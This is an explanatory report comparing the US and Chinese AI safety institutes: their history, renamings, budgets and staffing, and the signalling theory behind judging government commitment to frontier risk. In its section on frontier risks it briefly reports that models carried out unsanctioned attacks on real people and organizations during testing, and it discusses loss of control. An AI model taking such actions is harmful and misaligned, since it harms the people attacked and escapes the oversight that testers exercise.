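# What US and Chinese AI safety institutes show about each government's commitment to managing frontier AI risk

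## What are the US and Chinese AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced artificial intelligence, or otherwise works to reduce its risks. The United States founded one of the first two in November 2023, inside a standards agency of the Commerce Department. It has had three names, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of eight existing universities and research institutions.

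Outsiders watch both institutes for signs of how the US and Chinese governments intend to handle the gravest risks of AI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the launch of the Chinese institute, CnAISDA, "a critical data point" on the state of the Chinese debate. How much anyone can learn from either institute depends on what kind of body it is, and the two have less in common than their shared label suggests.

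### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The models that count as frontier change quickly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Singer and colleagues saw it as confirmation that China could compete at the global frontier. By April 2026, the US center was evaluating a successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

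Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could do or help people do. A model might help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen, or help attackers shut down a power grid. Singer and colleagues separate these catastrophic risks from more immediate problems such as privacy violations, biased decisions and AI-generated images of child abuse. Some of the world's AI safety institutes work mainly on the immediate problems, so a government can run a busy institute that does very little about frontier risk.

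Loss of control is a frontier risk in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. Full loss of control has not happened, but testers have seen behavior that points towards it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, August 2026) reported that models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the British institute. Nobody had sanctioned the attacks, which fits the first part of the definition, but full loss of control would also require that people could not stop them.

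Chinese scientists also use the term. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), spoke at a CnAISDA workshop in Shanghai in July 2026. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Yao named three categories of frontier risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion.

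An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions about dangerous chemicals, or have it try to break into a simulated computer network. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The US center has put out a draft guide to uplift tests for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center. Pre-deployment testing is when an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it to the public. The British and American institutes have done this testing together.

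### Bletchley and the first two institutes

Britain and the United States each launched an AI Safety Institute at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Private companies were building the frontier models, so governments that wanted their own view of the dangers needed staff who could examine those models. The stated aim of the British institute is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute is known as the US AISI.

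China also attended the Bletchley summit and signed its closing declaration. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that a vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation of academics. The declaration's signatories, including the United States, resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". China had thus accepted in writing that frontier AI needed safety research, but it did not present an institute for another fifteen months.

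Other governments moved sooner, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of them committed to building a network of national institutes. China was not in the group, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments at the summit. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, but individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions.

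China's late start is weak evidence about Chinese attitudes, because indifference is only one possible explanation. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, listed others that observers were sharing privately: friction inside the Chinese bureaucracy, the organisers' wish to start with like-minded partners, or fear in Beijing of announcing an institute and then receiving no invitation. DigiChina could not tell which was right. The late start does help explain why the Chinese body, when it came, looked so much like a way to settle who should represent China abroad.

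The early institutes had three jobs, which DigiChina drew from the network's mission statement.

The institutes' first job is technical work on AI models, above all evaluation, and this is what most distinguishes them from ordinary research councils. The British and American institutes test models from companies in their own countries for abilities that could help an attacker, for instance in biology or hacking.

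They also research how to tell whether a model is safe enough. Singer and colleagues give the example of a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, set out so that others can check the reasoning step by step.

The institutes' remaining job is to make their findings useful to others, through standards and exchanges with counterparts abroad. For example, the US AISI published draft guidelines for comment and ran joint tests with the British institute, which let both governments examine the same model with the same methods.

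### The American center and its three names

The US AISI began inside NIST, a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. Under President Joe Biden, leading AI developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

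After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the institute's staff spent months waiting for changes. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the institute would be renamed within days. According to an early draft of the press release, it would keep largely the same responsibilities, including its international ones.

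On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the draft that Axios described was accurate, the administration had planned to keep the word "safety" in the name and dropped it within a week. In a combative statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the same statement, he gave the center the task of evaluating commercial AI systems and keeping them secure.

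People disagreed from the start about how much had changed. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, treated the announcement as a rebranding. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Brad Carson, president of the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carson thought the open question was whether Congress would give the center enough resources and authority. NIST has since used a stronger word, writing on its website that Lutnick "re-established" the institute as CAISI.

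The facts support Carson's reading more than Lutnick's rhetoric does. NIST (2025) said in a summary of that June's agency news that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST and would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and for joint research on commercial AI. Testing remained part of the center's job, but it now presented itself first as a service to industry.

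The center's third name came from a government-wide executive order. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which aimed to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released the same day. The order required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Documents with the force of statute were exempt.

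Despite its new name, the center is not an office for dealing with superintelligence as most people in the field understand it, which is a still hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) traced the order's definition to an existing section of the US Code, where artificial intelligence is any machine-based system, such as a film recommender, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also found that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

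NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which introduces the center under its new name, still describes it as industry's primary point of contact for testing and joint research. The wording is almost identical to that of June 2025, though "commercial AI systems", for example, is now "commercial SI systems".

CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, most likely in the last days of September, but the exact day is uncertain. The order makes 29 September the earliest plausible date. NIST last edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and the page now has the new term as its title. The center may well have changed its name in the same round of edits. The latest possible date is 8 November, when the Associated Press used the name CAISSI and wrote that the center had "until recently" been CAISI.

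### China's association

CnAISDA scheduled its launch for 11 February 2025, as a side event to the AI Action Summit that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The organisers' list of side events described CnAISDA as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". A few days before the launch, DigiChina found that the association's website was only in English, had several dead links, and named ten experts but no director.

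Eight institutions founded it. Two are China's best-known universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The last two belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is an influential technical think tank that published a framework for AI security as early as 2018. The other is the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), whose inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues because it had played little part in international discussions of AI. CCID helps run more than twenty industry bodies, including the national semiconductor association, so they guessed that it might be there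 to handle administration or to represent industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

The Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, often called Beijing-AISI, began work in September 2024, and a similarly named Shanghai group had started that July. Neither is a founding member of CnAISDA.

The American center is an office within a federal agency, while CnAISDA's place in the Chinese state is much less clear. DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was a formal government office, but noted that some members sit under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of government support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. CnAISDA's listed telephone number and address are both at Tsinghua.

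Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, as Singer and colleagues point out, so a loose structure is not in itself a sign that a government cares less. The same study found that CnAISDA gives more attention to catastrophic risk than many of the newer institutes do. The larger difference is CnAISDA's main role, which is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. In mid-2025 it showed few signs of testing Chinese models itself, though several of its members do.

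The China AI Safety and Development Association has a different name in Chinese, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese name puts development before safety and includes the word "research", which the English name omits. The English "association" suggests an organisation with members and perhaps a staff, while the Chinese "network" suggests less formal structure and is the more accurate description. The Chinese word for safety, 安全 (*anquan*), also means security and forms part of the terms for national security and cybersecurity.

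The Chinese body's English name may put "safety" first to please a foreign audience. DigiChina found an older website, first archived in September 2024, with the same Chinese name but the English title "China AI Development and Safety Network", which kept the Chinese word order. If the same people were behind both sites, someone later chose to reverse the order. But Xi Jinping's speeches often pair development with security, so a Chinese body with official backing would be expected to include both words in some order. In the American center's name, "standards" came before "innovation" in 2025 and now comes after it. Neither change is strong evidence of how a government will respond to a dangerous model.

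| Body | Date | Host | Legal form | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | November 2023 | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Unit of a non-regulatory federal agency | Setting standards for AI and testing it |
| CAISI | 3 June 2025 | NIST | Unit of a non-regulatory federal agency | Industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI |
| CAISSI | Between 29 September and 8 November 2026 | NIST | Unit of a non-regulatory federal agency | As for CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
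| CnAISDA | 11 February 2025 | No separate host agency; contact address at Tsinghua University | Network of eight existing institutions; formal tie to the government unclear | Platform for dialogue and cooperation between China and AI safety institutions abroad |

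## When does founding an institute show that a government means what it says?

Founding an institute is good evidence of a government's sincerity only if an insincere government would probably not have founded one. A government with little interest in frontier risk may still want an institute, because a small one is cheap and can get the government into international meetings. The institute's budget, what the government lets it do, and whether later leaders keep it are better evidence.

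### Three meanings of commitment

When people call a government committed, they may mean that its officials worry about a problem, that it has decided to act, or that it has made an arrangement that will outlast the officials who made it. In March 2025 China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, warned that AI development could be like "opening Pandora's box". The warning is some evidence of concern, but it did not oblige Beijing to do anything. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a decision to act, but Singer and colleagues note that Donald Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office.

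Scholars of international relations define "commitment" more narrowly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as a pledge to do or not do something in the future. The pledge is credible if others believe the government will keep it. Game theorists add that keeping it must still be the rational choice when the moment comes. For frontier risk, that moment might come when testers find that a company's very valuable model is dangerous. A committed government would hold the model back and accept the loss to its economy.

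Patell and Guest discuss a different pledge, an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, but two of the problems they describe also apply to frontier risk. The first, which they call "type shift", is a change in the government itself. Leaders lose office, and those who stay can change their minds, though standard models of signalling treat a government's aims as fixed. The second, "power shift", is a change in what is at stake. If AI makes a country far richer or stronger, a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial later, and a promise to hold back a dangerous model becomes harder to keep as such models become more valuable.

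### Costly signals

The theory of costly signals grew out of a problem in hiring. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence imagined an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones half as much, but it does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to applicants with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

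Suppose "enough" means 1.5 units of education. A less productive applicant who studied that long would earn 2, pay 1.5 and keep 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would earn uneducated. A more productive applicant would pay 0.75 and keep 1.25, so they would study, and the employer could tell the two groups apart. If the employer required only 0.8 units, less productive applicants would keep 1.2 by studying, so both groups would study and education would no longer distinguish them. In Spence's example, the requirement separates the groups only if it lies between 1 and 2.

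The hidden quality in a government is how seriously it takes frontier risk. Serious and unserious governments can both afford a small office with a website, and it costs them about the same. Legal power to delay a model's release is a better signal, because a government that fears a catastrophe would want to delay a dangerous model anyway, while one that cares only about growth would be giving up something it values. Acts like this, which an insincere actor would find too expensive or too binding to imitate, are called costly signals. The government need not intend the act as a signal, just as Spence's applicants need not think of their education as one.

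The employer in Spence's model hires many people, sees how they perform and corrects any mistaken beliefs about what education indicates about an applicant. Observers of governments can't yet check in the same way which kinds of institute go with which decisions, because very few governments have had to decide what to do about a dangerous frontier model.

The political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to foreign policy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes between sinking costs and tying hands. A leader who mobilises troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens next. Leaders who make public threats tie their own hands, because voters may punish them for backing down. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea that states gain credibility by limiting their own options back to the economist Thomas Schelling's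 work in the 1950s. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied these categories to AI, counting large investments in test facilities as sunk costs and public promises to test models as tied hands. A promise binds a government only to the extent that somebody can punish the government for breaking it. In the United States, a statute binds a president more than an executive order does, because only Congress can repeal it and courts can enforce it. Chinese law binds the country's top leaders less, since the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts.

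An institute's yearly budget fits neither of Fearon's categories well. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds a category for it, instalment costs, which a government will have to pay in the future whether or not anyone challenges it. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. A government can stop paying instalments, so Quek argues that others may doubt it will keep paying unless something also ties its hands. By that reasoning, an institute that Congress has written into law is a stronger signal than one that a commerce secretary could close.

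Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. With sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a no-cost one, and only a high cost made a signal more credible. The experiments measured what observers believed, which may not match what a sender intends. The results agree with Spence's arithmetic, in which a small cost doesn't distinguish one type of sender from another.

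A signal can also require so much sacrifice that even reliable states won't send it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, modelled a state that must give something up to join an international body and may then break its rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable state gains 5 from membership, while an unreliable state gains 3 from cheating, after accounting for the punishment. If joining requires a sacrifice of 2, both kinds of state can benefit from joining. If it requires 4, only the reliable state joins, so the other members can trust it. If it requires 6, neither joins.

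If a government can join a network of AI safety institutes by relabeling existing offices, joining is weak evidence of commitment, because a government that doesn't take the risk seriously could easily do the same. A ban on all frontier training would be so demanding that many governments that do take the risk seriously would still refuse to impose one, so a refusal is weak evidence that a government lacks commitment.

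### Institutes founded for legitimacy

Signalling theory assumes that a government weighs the downsides of its actions and may be bluffing. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, an explanation that doesn't require bluffing. A company may set up a safety department and hang No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

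Once the structure exists, the organisation often leaves it only loosely connected to the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, and performance data are no longer visible. In their examples, hospitals try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of what pupils have learned. The organisation avoids close inspection because it would expose the gap between the structure and the work, and outsiders often cooperate by accepting its credentials without checking them.

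Meyer and Rowan wrote about schools, hospitals and firms, but their argument also applies to governments. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, other countries with ambitions in AI had a model to copy. If they copied it to gain legitimacy, their institutes should have similar names but do very different work. The newer institutes' lighter attention to catastrophic risk is some sign of this. Singer and colleagues note that when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. But the two governments may have thought other risks more urgent.

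An institute founded for appearances could still become useful if it hired people who took its purpose seriously, so founding one for show is not the same as fraud. Meyer and Rowan observed that people who believe in a structure often work informally to make it succeed. The best evidence that an institute is doing its stated job is work that others can check, such as published test results, especially unwelcome ones about models from its own country. A lack of published results is harder to interpret, because testers who learn how a model could help someone make a pathogen have good reason to keep the details secret.

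### Other reasons to found an institute

A government may found an institute to get a seat in international talks. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources, concluded that this was probably the main reason Beijing backed CnAISDA. They also thought the experts leading it were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. The officials who approve an institute can thus have different aims from the people who run it.

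A government may also found an institute to serve industry. Companies may prefer to deal with one government office, and a favourable government test can reassure their customers. The US center describes itself as industry's primary point of contact, which fits this motive, but a center focused mainly on frontier risk would also need good relations with developers.

Governments also want to know how capable their rivals' models are, and an institute can tell them by testing those models. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro could serve that purpose as well as safety.

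Finally, agencies and universities compete for money and status. Singer and colleagues suggest that the new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were among several groups bidding in 2024 to become China's national institute. The government settled on a network, so it didn't have to choose one of them.

Each motive would lead an observer to expect a different kind of institute.

| Main motive | Budget | Staff | Powers | Main audience |
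|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about frontier risk | Grows as models become more capable | Many technical testers | Access to models before release, and a way to delay dangerous ones | Ministers, regulators and developers at home |
| Legitimacy | Enough to keep the institute visible | Respected names, few testers | None needed | The public and other governments |
| Seat in international talks | Small, mostly for meetings | Diplomats and senior academics | None needed | Foreign institutes |
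| Service to industry | Moderate | Specialists in testing and standards | Voluntary agreements | Domestic companies and their customers |
| Intelligence on a rival | Possibly large | Technical testers and analysts | Few over domestic developers | Security agencies and political leaders |
| Bureaucratic ambition | As much as the host can get | Growing, whatever the task | Any that the host can win from other agencies | Senior officials who allocate money |

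Governments will found institutes for a mix of these motives. A large budget may reflect concern about frontier risk, but it may also reflect a wish to spy on a rival or an agency's ambition, so it isn't enough evidence by itself. Power over domestic developers is stronger evidence of concern, because a government that wants only a seat in international talks or good relations with industry has little reason to give an institute that power.

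### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more often the evidence turns up when the belief is true than when it is false. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often serious and unserious governments do these things.

Imagine 200 governments, of which 100 are serious about frontier risk and 100 are not. An observer who knows nothing else about one of them should give even odds that it is serious. Now suppose that 90 of the serious governments would found an institute, and so would 60 of the unserious ones. Of the 150 governments with an institute, 90 are serious, so learning that a government has one should raise the observer's belief from 50% to 60%. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

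P(serious | institute) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

Binding powers over developers are rarer, and they better distinguish serious governments from unserious ones. Suppose 40 of the serious governments would grant them and only 5 of the unserious ones. Every row of the table starts from even odds that a government is serious.

| What the observer learns | Serious governments | Unserious governments | Belief that the government is serious |
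|---|---|---|---|
| It has an institute | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| It has no institute | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20% |
| It has granted binding powers | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 89% |
| It has not granted binding powers | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 | about 39% |

With these numbers, having an institute is weak evidence that a government is serious, while lacking one is fairly strong evidence that it isn't. Granting binding powers is strong evidence of seriousness, but withholding them lowers the probability that a government is serious only to about 39%, because most serious governments withhold them too.

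Suppose a government has an institute but has granted no binding powers. If these two facts are independent among serious governments, and also among unserious ones, the observer should put the probability that this government is serious at about 49%, almost the same as before learning either fact.

The result depends heavily on the figure for unserious governments. If 20 of them would grant binding powers, perhaps to control the political content that AI models produce, such powers would raise the belief only to 67%. Two careful observers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same law because they disagree about why else a government might have passed it.

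### Objections to the method

People and institutions within a government can differ in how seriously they take AI risk. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as a victory for a group of Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, within a system whose immediate priority was economic growth. In Washington, a president, Congress and the Commerce Department can all want different things from the same center. An institute can still be evidence of commitment, but whose commitment it shows depends on who gave something up for it. Scientists who lend their names to an institute show their own concern, while yearly funding from a legislature or a leader's acceptance of limits on favored companies is evidence of commitment higher in government.

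An institute may be small only because the field is young. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary by the same researchers as the Carnegie study, called Chinese efforts on catastrophic risk "zygotic" and said CnAISDA could be the start of something important. The researchers thought a larger domestic role for it would be stronger evidence that China's leaders were focused on frontier risk. That seems right, because testing and restraining Chinese models would burden Chinese companies, while a panel discussion with foreigners would not. An institute's newness can reasonably explain a small budget in its first year or two, but it becomes a weaker explanation if models grow much more capable and the budget stays the same.

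A government with strong regulators elsewhere might also not need a powerful institute. China's internet regulator and several ministries already shape its AI rules, so CnAISDA's lack of powers could reflect a division of labour. In the example above, "no binding powers" therefore has to mean none anywhere in the government. The same applies to Washington, where other agencies might hold powers that the center lacks. In both countries, these powers are relevant only if they cover frontier risk. Singer and colleagues point out that the safety assessments in China's 2023 rules on generative AI were aimed mainly at politically sensitive content, a different concern from loss of control.

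### Tests for Washington and Beijing

A fair comparison puts the same questions to both governments:

- **Money and staff.** Does the government pay for enough skilled people to examine frontier models, and does it keep paying as the models improve?
- **Powers.** Can the institute, or any other part of the government, make a developer hand over a model for testing or delay its release?
- **Work.** Does the institute test for frontier risks, including in models from its own country, or does it mainly hold meetings?
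- **Independence.** Can it publish findings that embarrass its government or a leading domestic company?
- **Audience.** Do its findings change what officials and developers do at home, or does it mostly address foreigners?
- **Durability.** Would the arrangement survive a leader who did not share its founders' concern? The US center kept many of its functions after the change of president in 2025, which counts in its favour, although a new administration may keep an institute for reasons of its own.

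## How much money and how many people do the institutes have?

Congress has provided about $10 million for the US center each fiscal year since 2024. That is roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets, and it probably pays for two or three dozen people. CnAISDA had no budget or dedicated staff of its own in 2025, although its members are large institutions with other funding.

### The American budget, year by year

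The US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year it ends in, so fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025. The president sends Congress a budget request. The House and Senate then write their own spending bills and negotiate a common version for the president to sign. If they don't finish before the fiscal year starts, Congress usually passes a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate.

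The center's budget stayed the same through a change of president and a change of name. According to FedScoop's July 2026 article *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years.

Trump signed the 2026 appropriation on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Congress attached a statement explaining how agencies should spend the money. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center. NIST would go against the statement if it spent less than $55 million on AI, but it could give the center less than $10 million.

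NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* has figures for the agency's whole AI programme, which includes the center. One full-time equivalent in the table is one person working full time for a year, or two people each working full time for six months.

| Fiscal year | US center | NIST's AI programme | AI positions (full-time equivalents) | NIST in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | $51 million | 81 (67) | $1,157 million |
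| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $56 million | 93 (82) | $1,847 million |
| 2027, requested | $27 million | $73 million | 127 (111) | $854 million |

NIST's total for 2026 includes $663 million for projects that members of Congress chose individually. That left $1,184 million for the agency's own work, and the center's $10 million was less than 1% of that.

In 2025, NIST committed $38.2 million of the AI programme's $51 million, or about 75%, while its quantum and biotechnology programmes each committed about 97% of theirs. NIST gives no reason. For part of the year, the institute's staff were waiting to learn what the new administration would do with them, and an agency unsure of a unit's future may well put off hiring and contracts. But the figures cover the whole AI programme, so the center may not have been the part that underspent.

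For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for the center, $16 million more than its base of $11 million. AI was the only NIST programme it proposed to expand. It proposed to cut nearly everything else, including quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, which shows a real preference for AI over NIST's other work.

NIST gave mixed reasons for the increase. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST mentioned chemical, biological and cyber threats, as well as America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A government would want most of this testing whether it was worried about frontier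 risk or mainly wanted to monitor Chinese models.

NIST also set a target of publishing eight evaluation reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027, rising to twelve by 2029, if it got the extra money. Without the money, it expected to publish four, rising to five.

Congress has not yet decided NIST's funding for fiscal year 2027. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reported that the committee advanced its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026. The bill gives NIST's research programmes $725 million, excluding local projects. The committee's Democrats put that at $119 million below the year before, and it is about $4 million below the president's request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own proposal, the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which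 lists AI among the fields of NIST research it supports.

CAISI has probably begun fiscal 2027 on about the same $10 million as before, because it is running on stopgap funding. On 1 September the House approved a law to keep the government running until 11 December 2026, according to Marcia Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled in mid-November.

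### Why the published figures differ

People who write about the center put its current budget at $10 million, $11 million or $15 million and the request for 2027 at $27 million or $28 million, and all five figures are defensible.

The $10 million is the ceiling in Congress's instructions for 2026. The $11 million is the base from which NIST calculated its 2027 request, and it is probably the same $10 million after an adjustment for inflation. NIST added $0.947 million for inflation to its AI programme before adding the new $16.053 million. If it credited the whole adjustment to the center, the sum would be (in millions of dollars):

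10 + 0.947 + 16.053 = 27

NIST does not set out this calculation, and the extra $1 million could instead be other NIST money that the center already uses.

The same adjustment probably explains the $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials from June 2026, describes an increase of $17 million, which would take the center from $11 million to $28 million. That $17 million is the $16.053 million plus the $0.947 million adjustment. If the $11 million base already included the adjustment, the officials counted it twice. Either way, the administration made one request, and the true figure is within about $1 million of $27 million.

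The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to give the center more money. IFP added the center's 2026 appropriation to half of a $10 million loan covering fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to update their technology. The loan predates the center's 2025 overhaul and had a narrower purpose, but IFP had good reason to include it because it paid for model evaluation tools and technical research.

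Official records only partly confirm the loan. NIST lists a transfer of $4.3 million in 2025 from the General Services Administration, the agency that manages the fund, "for IT modernization". The amount is close to half of $10 million, but NIST does not connect it to the center by name, and it lists no similar transfer for 2026.

| Figure | What it counts | Official? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress told NIST to spend on the center from the 2026 appropriation | Yes |
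| $11 million | The center's base in the 2027 request, probably the $10 million plus inflation | Yes |
| $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | No, an estimate by IFP |
| $27 million | The 2027 request in NIST's budget submission | Yes |
| $28 million | The 2027 request on NIST's slides | Yes |

The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. If IFP is right and nothing has replaced it, the center's funding has fallen by a third this year, from about $15 million to about $10 million. The appropriations don't show this drop because they haven't changed.

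### How many people the US center has

NIST's budget submission counts staff for the whole AI programme and not for the center alone, but the budget allows a rough guess. IFP estimated that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for about 28, with nothing left for computing or contracts. NIST's request would fund 34 new positions with $16 million, and at that rate $10 million would support about 21. The center could have more people at work than either figure, since it also takes guest researchers whom other organisations may pay.

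The institute's staff were most at risk of losing their jobs in early 2025. The institute was barely a year old when Trump returned to office, so most of its staff were recent hires, who have weak job protection in the federal civil service. In February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, and the institute's staff were among those at risk.

It is hard to tell how many people the institute lost. NIST's research account fell 8%, from 2,675 positions in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, but the AI programme grew from 81 to 93. In 2025 the AI programme had 67 full-time equivalents for its 81 positions, or 83%. The quantum and biotechnology programmes had the same percentage, so these figures don't show that AI lost a larger share of its people than other fields did. But they are weak evidence, because such similar percentages suggest that NIST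 may have spread one estimate across its programmes, and because hiring elsewhere in the AI programme could hide losses at the center.

By the end of 2025 the center was recruiting again. Kristen Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reported NIST's 19 December announcement that it was seeking AI experts for the center through federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits. The center had offices in San Francisco and Washington and seventeen tasks from the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, structural biologists, and cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists, the skills a government would need to test for frontier risks.

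The 34 positions in the 2027 request include five AI research scientists, five scientists who specialise in evaluations and two senior experts in attacking computer systems. NIST expected to fill them gradually, so they would amount to only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Most of the technical posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP thinks the center needs to offer at least the top of the government's ordinary pay scale, which it put at $195,200, and more for team leaders.

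More money alone may not produce a larger staff, partly because pay is low. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that experts in testing AI could easily earn more at private companies. He hoped they would come for "tours of duty", a few years of public service in the middle of a private career. A center staffed this way would have to keep replacing people soon after they had learned the job.

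More recently, the center has been losing people. The Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026 mentioned departures without counting them. The month before, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Three people could be a tenth of the center's staff of two or three dozen.

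### The British institute and the cost of the work

The Associated Press put the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The British institute also has far more people, and in 2025 it advertised having more than 100 technical staff. Yet most of the leading AI developers are American. IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to its center as Britain devotes to its institute.

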